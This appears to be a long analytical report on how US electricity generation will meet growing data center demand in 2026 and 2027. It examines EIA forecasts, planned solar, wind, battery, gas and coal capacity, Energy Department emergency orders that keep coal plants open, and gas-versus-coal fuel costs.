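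Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, describes rules that utilities and regulators are adopting to weed out speculative requests. These include special tariffs for very large customers, which typically require deposits and long commitments to pay for power. Martucci reports that the effort is complicated by how utilities make their profits, because a regulated utility earns a return on what it builds and so has less reason to doubt a customer who would require new power lines.

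### The likely range

The table below converts the Berkeley figures into growth from 2025 to 2027, the period of EIA's forecast, by assuming that data centers' use grows at a constant rate from 176 BkWh in 2023 to each endpoint. For the low and high ends of the newer report, it estimates use in 2030 from the percentages, holding all other electricity use fixed.

| Endpoint | Implied use in 2025 (BkWh) | Implied use in 2027 | Increase | Share of EIA's total growth |
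|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 report, low: 325 in 2028 | 225 | 288 | +63 | 39% |
| Smith and colleagues, low: about 510 in 2030 | 238 | 323 | +85 | 53% |
| Smith and colleagues, reference: 649 in 2030 | 256 | 371 | +115 | 71% |
| Smith and colleagues, high: about 880 in 2030 | 278 | 440 | +162 | 101% |

The reference estimate is 16 BkWh more than all the commercial growth in EIA's forecast. Both could be right if other commercial customers cut their use by a little over 1% in two years, or if EIA counts some data centers under industrial or direct use. Growth may also come later than it would at a constant rate, with more of the new servers starting up after 2027. EIA's forecast may also be too low. The high estimate is much harder to reconcile with the forecast, because data centers alone would have to account for all the growth in US electricity use.

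Data centers account for less of the added demand if other commercial customers also use more electricity. Those customers used roughly 1,240 BkWh in 2025. If their use grows by 1% a year, they add 25 BkWh by 2027 and data centers add about 74. If it grows by 1.5% a year, data centers add about 62 BkWh, close to the low end of the range in the 2024 report.

The best supported estimate is therefore that data centers will add about 60 to 100 BkWh of demand between 2025 and 2027, or roughly 40% to 60% of the growth in US electricity use that EIA expects over that period. The upper half of that range is more likely, since even the low end of the newer Berkeley report implies 85 BkWh. Because some electricity is lost on the way to the meter, power plants would have to generate about 65 to 105 BkWh more in 2027 than in 2025 to meet that demand.

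## What power companies plan to build and close

Most of the solar and wind growth in EIA's forecast, and much of coal's decline, comes from plans that power companies have reported to the agency. In November, EIA expected companies to open 72 GW of solar capacity and 20 GW of wind capacity in 2026 and 2027. It also listed 13 GW of coal capacity due to close by the end of 2027. Companies opened about four-fifths of the capacity they had planned for each year in 2024 and 2025, but in 2025 they closed only a third of the coal capacity they had planned to close.

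### The monthly survey of generators

EIA collects these plans through Form EIA-860M, a monthly update to its annual survey of power plants. Owners, operators and developers report which generators they are running, building, proposing and retiring. According to EcoPortal's *EE. UU. tiene 186 GW de proyectos eléctricos planificados sin construcción iniciada* (2026), a Spanish-language article on the July data, the survey covers every existing or proposed unit larger than one megawatt. This cutoff excludes rooftop solar but should include most of the turbines that data centers install for themselves.

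A generator can count as planned long before anyone starts building it. The July inventory listed 2,295 planned generators with a combined capacity of 278 GW. The analyst John Bistline sorted them by status:

| Status in July 2026 | Capacity (GW) |
|---|---|
| Developer has not started on regulatory approvals | 96.1 |
| Approvals pending | 63.3 |
| Approved, but construction not started | 26.2 |
| Under construction, less than half complete | 54.9 |
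| Under construction, more than half complete | 25.5 |
| Complete, but not yet operating | 11.9 |

Companies had scheduled 53.4 GW of new capacity for the rest of 2026 and 91.6 GW for 2027. Only 92 GW of that 145 GW total was under construction or complete. To meet the schedule, companies would have to finish those projects and also build the remaining 53 GW, which they hadn't started, by the end of 2027, about 17 months later. Solar farms and batteries are quick to build, so some of this is feasible, but probably not all.

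EIA doesn't seem to copy developers' dates straight into its forecast. At the end of 2025, developers planned to open 43.4 GW of solar in 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Turvill (2026) reported in *EIA Energy Outlook* that the January STEO had only 32.1 GW, and the capacity table in the November edition implies about 31 GW. Either EIA allows for delays or developers have pushed back a lot of solar since the start of the year. Either way, the forecast's 2026 figure already reflects much of the usual shortfall from developers' plans.

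### From gigawatts to kilowatthours

The table below converts the planned capacity changes into generation, using 2024 capacity factors for solar and wind and the 2025 factor for coal. The last column is based on the assumption that companies open and close plants evenly through each year, with half of the coal closures in 2026 and half in 2027.

| Change in 2026 and 2027 | Capacity (GW) | Capacity factor | Output in a full year (BkWh) | Effect on output in 2027 (BkWh) |
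|---|---|---|---|---|
| New solar farms | +72 | 23.4% | +148 | +105 |
| New wind farms | +20 | 34.3% | +60 | +45 |
| Coal closures | −13 | 48.7% | −55 | −42 |

The last column is smaller because a plant that opens on July 1 runs for only half of its first year. The 40 GW of solar that EIA expects in 2027 would produce about 41 BkWh that year and 82 BkWh in 2028. A solar farm that opens in October produces less than a quarter of a full year's output in its first year, because it misses the summer.

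Solar farms that opened partway through 2025 will run for all of 2027, which adds about 30 BkWh more to solar's growth between those years. That brings the total to about the 134 BkWh estimated earlier.

The coal figure of 42 BkWh is probably too high, because owners tend to close units that run less than average and several of the units due to close in 2026 are still open. Even so, it is well below the 60 to 98 BkWh decline in coal generation that EIA's shares and growth rates imply, so the remaining coal plants would have to run less too.

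### Gas and nuclear plants

Developers planned to open 6.3 GW of gas capacity in 2026, including 3.3 GW of combined-cycle plants and 2.8 GW of combustion turbines, which mostly run when demand peaks. At typical capacity factors, the new plants would generate about 21 billion kWh in a full year, nearly all of it from the combined-cycle plants. Owners also planned to close 4.6 GW of gas capacity, mostly old steam units, according to EIA's *Retirement delays of U.S. electric generating capacity may continue in 2026* (2026), so total gas capacity would grow by 1.7 GW.

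But gas generation can grow without new plants. Existing gas plants run at about 40% of capacity, and raising that by one percentage point would add about 43 BkWh a year, twice the output of the new plants. Some of the spare capacity is in peaking plants that are expensive to run, but gas could still supply data centers with far more additional electricity than the new plants alone would provide.

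Nuclear power has no comparable reserve, because reactors already run almost continuously. SolarQuarter's *Solar, Wind and Batteries to Dominate New U.S. Power Capacity in 2026* (2026) reported that EIA's data showed no net additions of nuclear capacity over the following 12 months. Taylor and Reolfi's *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (2026), which analyzed the survey for the Environmental Defense Fund, found 2.2 GW of new nuclear capacity planned to open in 2032.

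### Batteries

Batteries made up 28% of the capacity that developers planned to open in 2026, second to solar, but they don't generate electricity. Operators store power when wholesale prices are low and sell it when prices are high, as Energy-Storage.news' *US on track to double BESS capacity by 2028, EIA reports* explains. On a grid with a lot of solar power, batteries usually charge around midday and discharge in the evening.

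Suppose companies install 26 GW of batteries that can each run at full capacity for four hours, and operators discharge them fully once a day. The batteries would deliver about 38 BkWh a year. If they return 85% of the electricity they take in, charging them would use about 45 BkWh, so they would lower EIA's total for net generation by about 7 BkWh.

Batteries can still reduce the use of fossil fuels by replacing power from gas plants in the evening and by storing solar power that grid operators would otherwise have to turn away. Developers increasingly build solar plants and batteries together, according to EIA's *The share of solar generation with co-located battery storage is increasing* (2026).

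The US had 55.7 GW of large batteries at the end of September 2026, 18.2 GW more than a year earlier, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA: US Battery Fleet Hits 55.7 GW* (2026). Developers planned to add another 24.3 GW by September 2027. Walton reports that EIA expects the power sector could install more than 26 GW in all of 2027.

That would be at least 43% more than in the latest 12 months. Developers had planned 24.3 GW of batteries for 2026, but S&P Global (2026) reported lower forecasts of 20.2 GW from Benchmark and about 16 GW from Horizons. A battery shortfall would leave gas and coal plants to meet more of the evening demand, though it would not directly lower the generation forecast.

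### How much of the planned capacity opens on time

This table compares companies' plans at the start of each year with what they completed. The 2024 plan comes from EIA's *Solar and battery storage to make up 81%* (2024). The 2024 result and 2025 building plans come from Utility Dive's *Solar and battery storage will lead new generation in 2025* (2025). The other figures come from EIA's two February 2026 articles on additions and closures.

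| Plan | Planned (GW) | Completed (GW) | Share completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New capacity, 2024 | 62.8 | 48.6 | 77% |
| New capacity, 2025 | 63 | 53 | 84% |
| New solar capacity, 2025 | 32.5 | 27.2 | 84% |
| All closures, 2025 | 12.3 | 4.6 | 37% |
| Coal closures, 2025 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 33% |

Developers can be too optimistic even about the next six months. According to EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity* (2025), published that August, developers had opened 12 GW of solar in the first half of the year and planned to open another 21 GW in the second half. They ended up opening about 15 GW in the second half.

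Most of the missing capacity seems to be delayed rather than canceled. Taylor and Reolfi found that developers canceled 4.7% of their planned renewable and battery capacity in 2025 and 2.9% of their planned fossil capacity. But cancellations of renewable and battery projects have risen since 2022, while fossil cancellations fell in 2024 and have stayed low.

The plans for 2026 look hard to meet. At the end of July, companies still had 53.4 GW scheduled, about as much as they had opened in all of 2025. *So Much Solar* (Gearino, 2026) reviews the list of every US power plant that opened in the first half of the year. Companies opened 11.5 GW of solar, 8.2 GW of batteries and 2.7 GW of fossil capacity in that period, according to Goodlede's *Utility-Scale Solar Led US Power Plant Additions in First Half of 2026*. To reach the 31 GW of solar in EIA's November forecast, developers would have to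 open 19.5 GW in the second half, about 28% more than in the second half of 2025.

EIA's conclusion about renewables would hold even if a fifth of the solar and wind capacity in the forecast for 2026 and 2027 opened too late to generate anything by the end of 2027. Their combined output in 2027 would be about 30 BkWh lower, so it would grow by roughly 160 BkWh from 2025 instead of 190. That is still nearly as much as the 168 BkWh growth in total generation. Gas and coal plants would have to supply most of the missing 30 BkWh.

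### Tax credits, federal permits and gas turbines

Developers of wind and solar farms have a strong reason to finish by the end of 2027. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 had kept federal tax credits for these projects in place until at least 2032, but Taylor and Reolfi explain that the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 ended them early. A project now qualifies only if its developer began construction by July 2026 or puts it into service by the end of 2027.

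Developers who met the July deadline have more time to open their projects than those who missed it. In July, according to EcoPortal, developers had not started construction on 64% of the 121 GW of planned solar capacity, or about 77 GW. Some of those projects may still have met the deadline, because the tax rules may define the start of construction differently from EIA's survey.

Solar plants that open at the end of 2027 would add to that year's capacity but generate little power before the year ends. If developers opened all of the year's 40 GW of solar in the last days of December, EIA's year-end capacity forecast would be right, but solar output in 2027 would be about 41 BkWh lower than if the openings were spread evenly over the year.

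Federal permits are another obstacle. Taylor and Reolfi write that the Trump administration has blocked permits for renewable projects on federal land, including what would have been the country's largest solar project, in Nevada. They say it has also halted offshore wind projects, paid developers to cancel some, and banned imports of solar inverters, which convert a solar panel's output into the kind of current the grid uses. Courts have reversed some of these actions. The Environmental Defense Fund opposes the administration's policies, but EIA's data confirm that offshore wind projects have slipped. In February 2025, developers expected to open Vineyard Wind 1 and Revolution Wind that year, according to CleanTechnica's *Solar & Battery Storage to Lead New U.S. Generating Capacity Additions* (2025). A year later, both were on EIA's list for 2026. Together they account for 1.5 GW, a fifth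 of the wind capacity planned for 2025.

The main constraint on new gas plants is the limited supply of turbines. Taylor and Reolfi cite it as an obstacle, along with uncertainty about data center demand. In July 2026, companies had plans for 63 GW of gas capacity but had not started building 81% of it, leaving about 12 GW under construction or complete. A plant without a turbine on order has little chance of opening before EIA's forecast ends in December 2027.

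Gas could make up a larger share of new capacity after 2027. If all 63 GW of planned gas capacity were combined-cycle plants, they could generate about 330 BkWh a year, compared with 248 BkWh from the 121 GW of planned solar. Some will be peaking plants, so actual gas generation would be lower. Taylor and Reolfi also adjusted for capacity factors and found that planned gas capacity is now comparable to planned solar and wind capacity.

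Counts that include more tentative projects are much higher. In July, S&P Global (2026) put fossil capacity in planning or early construction at 156.9 GW, about 98% of it gas and only 1% more than in the previous quarter. Analysts told S&P that companies may be moving from announcing projects to getting permits, contracts and financing for them, but cautioned against reading much into one quarter.

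### Emergency orders for coal plants

The Department of Energy has kept several coal plants open past their planned closing dates under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which it can use during a war or when it finds that an emergency exists. The law's examples of causes of an emergency include "a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy" and shortages of electricity, generating facilities or fuel.

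In May 2025, days before Consumers Energy was due to close its J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan, the Department of Energy ordered the plant to stay available for 90 days. It has kept renewing the order since. The seventh order runs from November 15, 2026, to February 12, 2027, according to the department's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026).

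The department has also issued orders for Centralia in Washington state, Schahfer and Culley in Indiana, and Craig in Colorado, as Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) reports. On November 30, the department ordered the Orlando Utilities Commission to keep Unit 1 of its Stanton plant in Florida available through February. The utility had planned to put the unit into extended shutdown in June 2026.

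EIA lists 1,331 MW of capacity at Campbell, 722 MW at the two Schahfer units, 427 MW at Craig Unit 1 and 90 MW at Culley Unit 2, a total of 2.6 GW. Adding Stanton but not Centralia brings the total to about 3 GW. If that capacity ran as much as the average coal plant did in 2025, it would generate about 13 BkWh a year, or 0.3% of the power sector's total.

The plants may run less than that, because the department orders them only to be available, not to run all the time. For Campbell, it told the grid operator to use "economic dispatch", which means running the plant when it is cheaper than the alternatives. Stanton generated 66,230 megawatthours from January 31 to February 6, 2026, around the time of winter storm Fern, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026). That is an average of about 394 MW, but only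 0.07 BkWh in total.

The department argues that plants like these prevent blackouts when demand is very high and wind or solar output may be low. It says a winter assessment by federal regulators and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid reliability standards, showed that the grid needed plants like Campbell during the cold weather of early 2026. Stanton's output during that period shows that a coal plant can help in an emergency. But Stanton's planned shutdown was still months away, so its output is little evidence of the value of postponing closures.

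The department also credits the administration with saving more than 17 GW of coal capacity from closing in 2025. That is more than twice the 8.0 GW owners had scheduled to close that year, so the department must be counting plants with later closing dates or using a broader definition of "saved". Orders are only part of the reason that less coal capacity closed than planned. EIA's list of coal units with closures postponed from 2025 to 2026 includes 951 MW at South Oak Creek in Wisconsin and Comanche in Colorado, and Jones Day doesn't list either plant as under orders. Taylor and Reolfi report that owners have also cited expected growth in demand when delaying closures.

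Critics say Campbell was not needed. Its owner, Michigan's regulators and the regional grid operator spent years preparing for its closure and arranging replacement generation, according to *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). The article's writers filed a brief in the case against the order. The critics have a good point, although closure plans can become outdated. Taylor and Reolfi note that utilities have raised their demand forecasts every year since 2021.

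The orders are also expensive. Campbell's owner, Consumers Energy, estimates that keeping the plant open costs more than $600,000 a day, according to Earthjustice, which represents groups challenging the Campbell order. By mid-November 2026, the company had spent more than $300 million (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). It wants to recover its costs from electricity customers.

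On September 11, 2026, a federal appeals court threw out the first Campbell order 3–0 in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (D.C. Cir. 2026). The court held that the Energy Department may use section 202(c) only when a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply requires the department, rather than the states, to act immediately. The judges noted that regulators had found Campbell's replacements would more than offset its lost generation. The department issued its seventh order two months later, and environmental groups are considering another challenge.

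EIA does not appear to assume that the department will keep renewing its orders. In January, it based its coal forecast on "existing policies and scheduled retirements planned by plant operators", and in February it warned that new or renewed orders could change the closures planned for 2026. Owners had planned to close 6.4 GW of coal capacity that year, but some of those closures have already been delayed. Campbell, for example, must now stay available into February 2027.

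If owners close only a third of the 13 GW on schedule, as they did with coal capacity in 2025, coal plants could generate up to about 28 BkWh more in 2027 than if all the closures happened on time. Coal's share of generation would be at most 0.6 percentage points higher, and coal output would still fall by roughly 30 to 70 BkWh from 2025. The increase would probably be smaller, because some of the extra output would replace generation from other coal plants.

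## What plants generated in 2025 and 2026, and how earlier forecasts fared

Unlike companies' construction plans, generation data for 2025 and 2026 show which plants actually ran as demand grew. The data can also be compared with EIA's earlier forecasts. EIA's forecasts for solar and wind have changed less than those for gas generation, which depends heavily on fuel prices, the weather and how fast demand grows.

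### Coal's rebound in 2025

Coal generation rose by 13% in 2025, to 731 BkWh, according to EIA. That increase of about 84 BkWh equals nearly three-quarters of the 116 BkWh growth in total US generation. Renewables added a similar amount, with output 8.7% higher in the first 11 months than a year earlier, as North American Clean Energy reports. Coal and renewables together grew by more than the total because gas generation fell by 3.7% over the same months. If December was similar, gas plants produced about 65 BkWh less in 2025 than in 2024.

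The main reason was the price of gas, which rose 60% at Henry Hub, from an average of $2.20 per million Btu in 2024 to $3.53 in 2025. In the summer of 2025 it was 36% higher than a year earlier, and generators switched to coal where they could, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Summer 2025 wrap-up* (2025). Temperatures that summer were close to normal, so heat doesn't explain the change.

The shift lasted all year. September was the tenth straight month that coal plants generated more than a year earlier, according to Argus Media's *US coal power rises again in September* (2025). Utility Dive reports that coal use in November was 17.9% higher than a year before, while total generation grew only 3.9%. The Henry Hub gas price rose 88.5% over the same 12 months, to $3.79.

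Besides gas prices, EIA cited strong heating demand early in the year and delayed coal plant closures as causes. Solar also grew quickly. Texas overtook California in large-scale solar in 2025, according to *Texas Seizes the Solar Crown From California* (Gearino, 2026).

### Generation in 2026

Coal and gas both reversed direction in 2026. The table shows how output changed from the same period a year earlier.

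| Source | 2025 | First half of 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | +13% | −11% | n/a |
| Natural gas | −3.7% (January to November) | +2% | +4% |
| Solar | n/a | +21% | n/a |
| Wind | n/a | +6% | +15% |
| Hydropower | n/a | +9% | Slightly lower |
| All renewables | +8.7% (January to November) | +10.9% | +13% |
| Total generation | +2.7% | +1.8% | n/a |

The figures for the first half of 2026 come from EIA's August forecast, except the one for all renewables, which comes from Electrek's *Renewables’ installed capacity to beat natural gas within a year* (2026). The summer figures come from Headwaters Wire's *US natural gas generation sets summer record as renewables gain share* (2026), which reports on an EIA article.

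In the first half of 2026, the power sector generated 37 BkWh more than a year earlier, while coal plants generated 39 BkWh less. Other sources therefore added about 76 BkWh. EIA's text gives most of their growth only in percentages. If half of each source's 2025 output came in the first half of that year, solar added about 31 BkWh, gas 17, wind 14 and hydropower 12. These estimates total 74 BkWh, close to the 76 BkWh increase.

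Coal use was still falling at the end of that period. Power plants burned 12.7% less coal in April than a year earlier, and 12.3% less in June, according to EIA's *What's New* (2026). In June, ABC News' *Solar generates more energy than coal in US for 1st time* (2026) described a report that solar had passed coal. This can only have been true for a short period, since coal plants will produce nearly twice as much electricity as solar farms over all of 2026.

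In 2026, the contiguous US had its warmest June to August in at least 132 years and its warmest September on record, Headwaters Wire reports. Gas plants generated 722 BkWh from June to September, a record for the season and 30 BkWh more than in the summer of 2025. Renewables generated 380 BkWh, also a summer record, up about 44 BkWh.

Renewables therefore added more generation than gas did, even in a summer when air conditioners raised demand sharply. Gas kept its 44% share of the combined output of gas, coal, nuclear and renewables, while the renewable share rose from 21% to 23%. Because these shares are rounded, they don't show whether coal and nuclear output together rose or fell.

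Part of the increase in renewables also came from the weather. Wind generation rose by 15%, but EIA's figures imply that wind capacity was only about 6% higher than in the summer of 2025. Stronger winds probably account for most of the difference, and they may not return in 2027. Solar's growth is more dependable because output has been growing about as fast as capacity, which reached 167 GW in August, 19% more than a year earlier.

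The heat raised coal generation in much of the country in August. Total US generation that month was 6.8% higher than a year earlier, and coal plants produced more in the Southeast, Florida, Texas and the mid-Atlantic, according to EIA. They produced less only in the West and the central states. But in eight of the first ten months of 2026, power plants burned less coal than a year earlier.

In the first nine months of 2026, the latest period with data, renewables supplied 27.6% of US electricity, up from 25.7% a year earlier, according to Sustainability Online's *Renewables generated 27.6% of US electricity in year to date* (2026). That share is higher than the STEO's, probably because it includes rooftop solar.

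### Drought and hydropower

Increased hydropower output helped meet demand early in 2026. Dams generated 13.9 BkWh more in the first quarter than a year earlier, but only about 12 BkWh (9%) more over the whole first half, so they probably produced slightly less in the second quarter than a year earlier.

EIA expected hydropower to fall by 3% in the second half of the year because of worsening drought in the West. The drought has been most severe in the Colorado River Basin. From April to August, hydropower in the Southwest was 19% lower than in 2025 and 28% lower than its ten-year average, according to EIA's *Today in Energy*. The region covers Arizona, New Mexico and small parts of Nevada and California.

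The drought's effect on national generation is small because most US hydropower comes from other regions, above all the Northwest. A 3% fall in hydropower in the second half would be about 4 BkWh, or 0.1% of the year's generation. The effect is larger on western grids. In August, wholesale power prices in the Northwest, California and the Southwest reached their highest levels in 12 months, while prices in the East and the central states were near their lowest. Heat and higher regional gas prices also contributed, so the drought's share is unclear.

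A dry 2027 could change which sources appear to meet new demand. If hydropower were 5% below EIA's forecast, gas and coal plants would have to generate about 13 BkWh more. That alone could erase the small decline in gas generation implied for 2027 or turn it into a small increase.

### How fuel prices move generation between gas and coal

Fuel switching means running gas plants more and coal plants less, or the reverse, as their relative fuel costs change. For each plant, the cost of fuel for one megawatt-hour (MWh, a thousand kilowatthours) is:

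fuel cost per MWh = price of fuel × fuel burned per MWh

The second term is the plant's heat rate, which is again 7 million Btu per MWh for the efficient gas plant and 10.5 million for the coal plant. The less efficient gas plant uses 8 million, the rate that EIA's monthly comparison of fuel costs implies for a typical gas plant.

The table applies the formula to Henry Hub prices. For every period, it uses the coal price that power plants paid in early 2026, $2.42 per million Btu, because most plants buy coal on long contracts and its price changes slowly. The February to December figure is EIA's October forecast for 2026 with January's actual price taken out.

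| Period | Gas price per million Btu | Efficient gas plant, per MWh | Less efficient gas plant, per MWh | Coal plant, per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.20 | $15.40 | $17.60 | $25.41 |
| 2025 | $3.53 | $24.71 | $28.24 | $25.41 |
| January 2026 | $7.72 | $54.04 | $61.76 | $25.41 |
| February to December 2026 | $3.09 | $21.63 | $24.72 | $25.41 |
| 2027 (forecast) | $3.16 | $22.12 | $25.28 | $25.41 |

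In 2024, both gas plants were much cheaper to run than the coal plant. At 2025 prices, the less efficient gas plant cost more to run than the coal plant, and the efficient one was only slightly cheaper. A grid operator choosing the cheapest plants would have run the coal plant before the less efficient gas plant, and the generation data show this change.

The less efficient of the two gas plants becomes more expensive to run than coal when gas reaches about $3.18, and the other does at about $3.63. The US has hundreds of gas and coal plants with different heat rates and transport costs, so generation shifts from gas to coal gradually as gas prices rise, not at a single price.

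During winter storm Fern in January 2026, heating demand rose while gas wells froze, and the Henry Hub gas price reached a record $30.72 on January 23, according to EIA. Power plants burned 43 million short tons of coal that month, 10% more than EIA had estimated. But once every available coal plant is running at full power, a higher gas price can't shift any more generation to coal. A month with gas at $7.72 therefore adds less to yearly coal generation than several months of cheap gas take away.

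These simplified costs slightly understate the cost of gas, because Henry Hub prices exclude delivery to the plant. EIA's own comparison for August 2026 shows a much wider gap, with gas at $22.09 per MWh and coal at $34.99. It uses the market price of central Appalachian coal, $3.24 per million Btu, which is a third more than the average power plant pays for coal. EIA calls the comparison illustrative because it also ignores fuel contract terms and emissions costs.

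### Why coal generation fell in 2026

EIA attributes coal's decline in 2026 to new wind and solar capacity and to a 9% fall in the price power plants paid for gas in the second and third quarters. It doesn't say how much each contributed.

Growth accounting can't show which sources met the growth in generation and which replaced coal. In the first half of the year, solar and wind generation rose by about 45 BkWh, while total generation rose by 37 BkWh and coal generation fell by 39 BkWh. We could credit solar and wind with meeting the growth, and gas and hydropower with replacing most of the lost coal. The figures fit equally well if solar and wind replaced the coal and gas and hydropower met most of the growth.

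Past changes in gas prices can be used to estimate their effect on coal generation. In 2025, the gas price rose by $1.33 and coal generation rose by 84 BkWh, or about 6 BkWh for each 10 cents. In February 2026, EIA raised its 2026 gas price forecast by 85 cents and its coal generation forecast by 27 BkWh, or about 3 BkWh for each 10 cents. Both figures probably overstate the effect of price, because cold weather also increased coal use.

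The price of gas is on course to average 44 cents less from February to December 2026 than it did in 2025, which would reduce coal generation by about 13 to 25 BkWh over those 11 months. EIA expects coal use to fall by 7% this year. If coal generation falls by the same percentage, the total decline will be about 51 BkWh, and cheaper gas would explain between a quarter and a half of it.

New solar and wind farms add 87 to 96 BkWh in 2026. Coal plants produced 30% of the combined output of coal and gas in 2025. If the new farms displace coal and gas in that proportion, they reduce coal generation by 26 to 29 BkWh. If they displace equal amounts of each, they reduce it by 44 to 48 BkWh. The actual reduction depends on where the farms are, since a solar farm in the coal-burning Midwest displaces more coal than one in California.

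New wind and solar have therefore probably done at least as much as cheap gas to reduce coal generation in 2026. The timing of the decline also supports this. If coal use fell as much in May as in April and June, coal generation fell by about 20 BkWh in the second quarter, when gas was cheap, and the remaining 19 BkWh or so of the decline came in the first quarter. Power plants paid an average of $6.57 for gas in the first quarter, so coal should have had the advantage. A few very expensive days raised that average, but cheap gas can't have been the main reason for the first-quarter decline.

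Most combinations of the estimates above don't fully explain why coal generation fell by 51 BkWh in 2026. Growing demand alone would have raised it by about 34 BkWh if coal plants had met 30% of the increase, so other factors must have lowered it by about 85 BkWh. Plant closures, the wet first quarter in the Northwest and the end of the cold-weather demand that lifted coal in 2025 may account for the rest.

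Cheap gas also affects data centers' emissions by changing which plants respond to extra demand. When gas is the cheaper fuel, gas plants tend to run first and coal plants stay in reserve. This can reduce coal's yearly total but make coal more likely to supply additional load on a hot afternoon. In August 2026, the Henry Hub price was at a 12-month low, yet coal's share of fossil fuel use rose in Texas, Florida and the Southeast, probably because many of the efficient gas plants were already running at high output.

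### How the forecast changed over a year

The table compares STEO editions from November 2025 to November 2026, listing the 2026 figure before the 2027 figure. The 2025 editions did not cover 2027. The December edition's growth figures come from SUN DAY Campaign's *Highlights of EIA's Latest "Short-Term Energy Outlook"* (2025), and the January edition's shares come from RTO Insider's *EIA Predicts Strongest Power Demand Growth in Quarter Century* (2026). The August edition's growth rates are calculated from EIA's totals and gas share.

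| Edition | Growth in generation | Henry Hub price | Coal share | Gas share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | n/a | $4.00 | 16% | 40% |
| December 2025 | 1.7% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| January 2026 | 1.1%, 2.6% | $3.46, $4.59 | 15%, 15% | 39%, 39% |
| February 2026 | n/a | $4.31, $4.38 | 16%, 15% | 40%, 39% |
| July 2026 | n/a | $3.67, $3.49 | n/a | n/a |
| August 2026 | 1.8%, about 2.7% | $3.44, $3.31 | 16%, 15% | 40%, 40% |
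| September 2026 | n/a | $3.43, $3.28 | 16%, 14% | 40%, 40% |
| October 2026 | n/a | $3.48, $3.16 | 16%, 15% | 40%, 39% |
| November 2026 | 2.7%, 1.2% | n/a | about 15%, 15% | close to 40% in both |

In January, EIA expected generation to grow slowly in 2026 and fast in 2027, reaching 4,423 BkWh. By November it had almost swapped the two growth rates, but its 2027 forecast had risen by only 20 BkWh, to 4,443. EIA had also raised its figure for 2025 by about 15 BkWh, so the forecast increase from 2025 to 2027 barely changed, from 163 BkWh to 168.

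That stability is partly luck. The hot summer raised generation in 2026, and about two-thirds of the year's growth comes in the second half. For 2027, EIA now assumes milder weather and less new demand in Texas. Its 2027 forecast was higher in between, and August's figures imply about 4,470 BkWh even after a first cut to the Texas forecast.

The gas price has been much harder to forecast. Between January and October, EIA cut its forecast for 2027 by 31%, from $4.59 to $3.16. Its January forecast for 2026, $3.46, was within 2 cents of its October forecast, but only because two errors canceled out. EIA did not foresee the price spike later in January or the low prices in the summer.

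EIA's forecast of coal's share of generation in 2027 has stayed at 14% or 15% throughout. Rounding exaggerates the change in the September edition, whose growth rates put coal generation at about 629 BkWh in 2027, or 14.2% of the total. Another 15 BkWh or so would round the share up to 15%. It is surprising that the share changed so little, given how far the gas price forecast fell. At 3 BkWh for each 10 cents, a price $1.43 lower should have removed about 43 BkWh of coal generation, or one percentage point of the total. Either coal generation in the model responds less to gas prices than that, or delayed closures and higher expected demand offset the effect.

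Solar has been the steadiest part of the forecast. In January, EIA expected solar generation to grow by 46% from 2025 to 2027. The yearly growth rates in its February and September forecasts imply 44% and 43%. Planned solar capacity additions over the two years rose from almost 70 GW to 72 GW. For wind, the implied growth was 13% in February and 12% in September. Changes in demand or gas prices during a year do little to alter companies' construction plans.

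EIA's forecast for gas generation has changed the most. In January, EIA expected gas plants to produce 1,711 BkWh in 2027, about 15 BkWh more than in 2025. In August, it expected growth of about 73 BkWh and named gas, along with solar, as a leading source of new generation. Gas's share of generation in the October forecast and total generation in the November forecast together imply growth of 9 to 53 BkWh. The forecast for solar and wind output is therefore more certain than the comparison with gas, and the claim that renewables will meet most of the growth depends on both.

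Since August, EIA has lowered its forecast of total generation in 2027 by about 28 BkWh and of gas generation by 20 to 64 BkWh, while its solar forecast has held steady. EIA expected less demand, and gas accounted for most or all of the reduction. This is weak evidence of how new demand from data centers affects generation, because EIA also changed its price and weather assumptions and its model takes companies' building plans as given. But it is consistent with the order in which grid operators call on plants.

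### Forecasts against outcomes

No recent study seems to have systematically compared many years of the STEO's electricity forecasts with what happened, so the best evidence of their accuracy is a few forecasts for 2026 that can already be checked.

EIA's *Natural gas for power generation flat this summer* (May 2026) forecast that gas plants would generate about as much from June to September as they had a year earlier. EIA expected overall demand to grow by 2% and renewables to cover most of the increase. Gas generation instead rose by 4%.

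EIA's forecast for gas generation failed because the summer was much hotter than normal and demand grew faster than EIA expected, and gas plants supplied much of the difference. If demand had grown by the expected 2%, the summer's generation would have risen by about 32 BkWh. Renewables added 44 BkWh, so gas generation could have stayed flat or even declined.

In the same May article, EIA predicted that gas use would set a new record in the summer of 2027, about 6% above the summers of 2025 and 2026. Gas generation set the record a year early, in the summer of 2026. By November, EIA expected gas generation to fall 1% in the summer of 2027, to about 715 BkWh, compared with the roughly 730 BkWh implied by its May forecast. In both May and November, EIA expected renewables to supply 25% of summer generation in 2027.

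EIA's forecasts of national generation shares have been fairly accurate a year ahead. In November 2025, EIA forecast that in 2026 gas would supply 40% of generation, renewables 26%, nuclear 18% and coal 16%. The October 2026 edition had the same figures, and the November edition implied a slightly lower coal share. This is a modest achievement because shares change slowly. Assuming no change from 2025 would have been off by only one percentage point for coal and two for renewables.

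EIA was much less accurate about where demand would grow. In November 2025, it expected electricity sales in the West South Central division, which includes Texas, to grow by 9.2% in 2026, or about 70 BkWh, and account for 66% of the country's growth. By September 2026, it expected the division to account for nearly 20% of national growth, or about 15 BkWh. Texas paused new data centers in August, too late to explain most of the shortfall.

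Much of this error is not visible in the national forecast because other regions grew faster than EIA had forecast. Expected growth in US electricity sales in 2026 fell from about 106 billion kWh to 78 billion, a much smaller change. The error still matters for which fuels supply the new load, because that depends on which grid serves it.

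## Texas, the PJM grid and plants built at data centers

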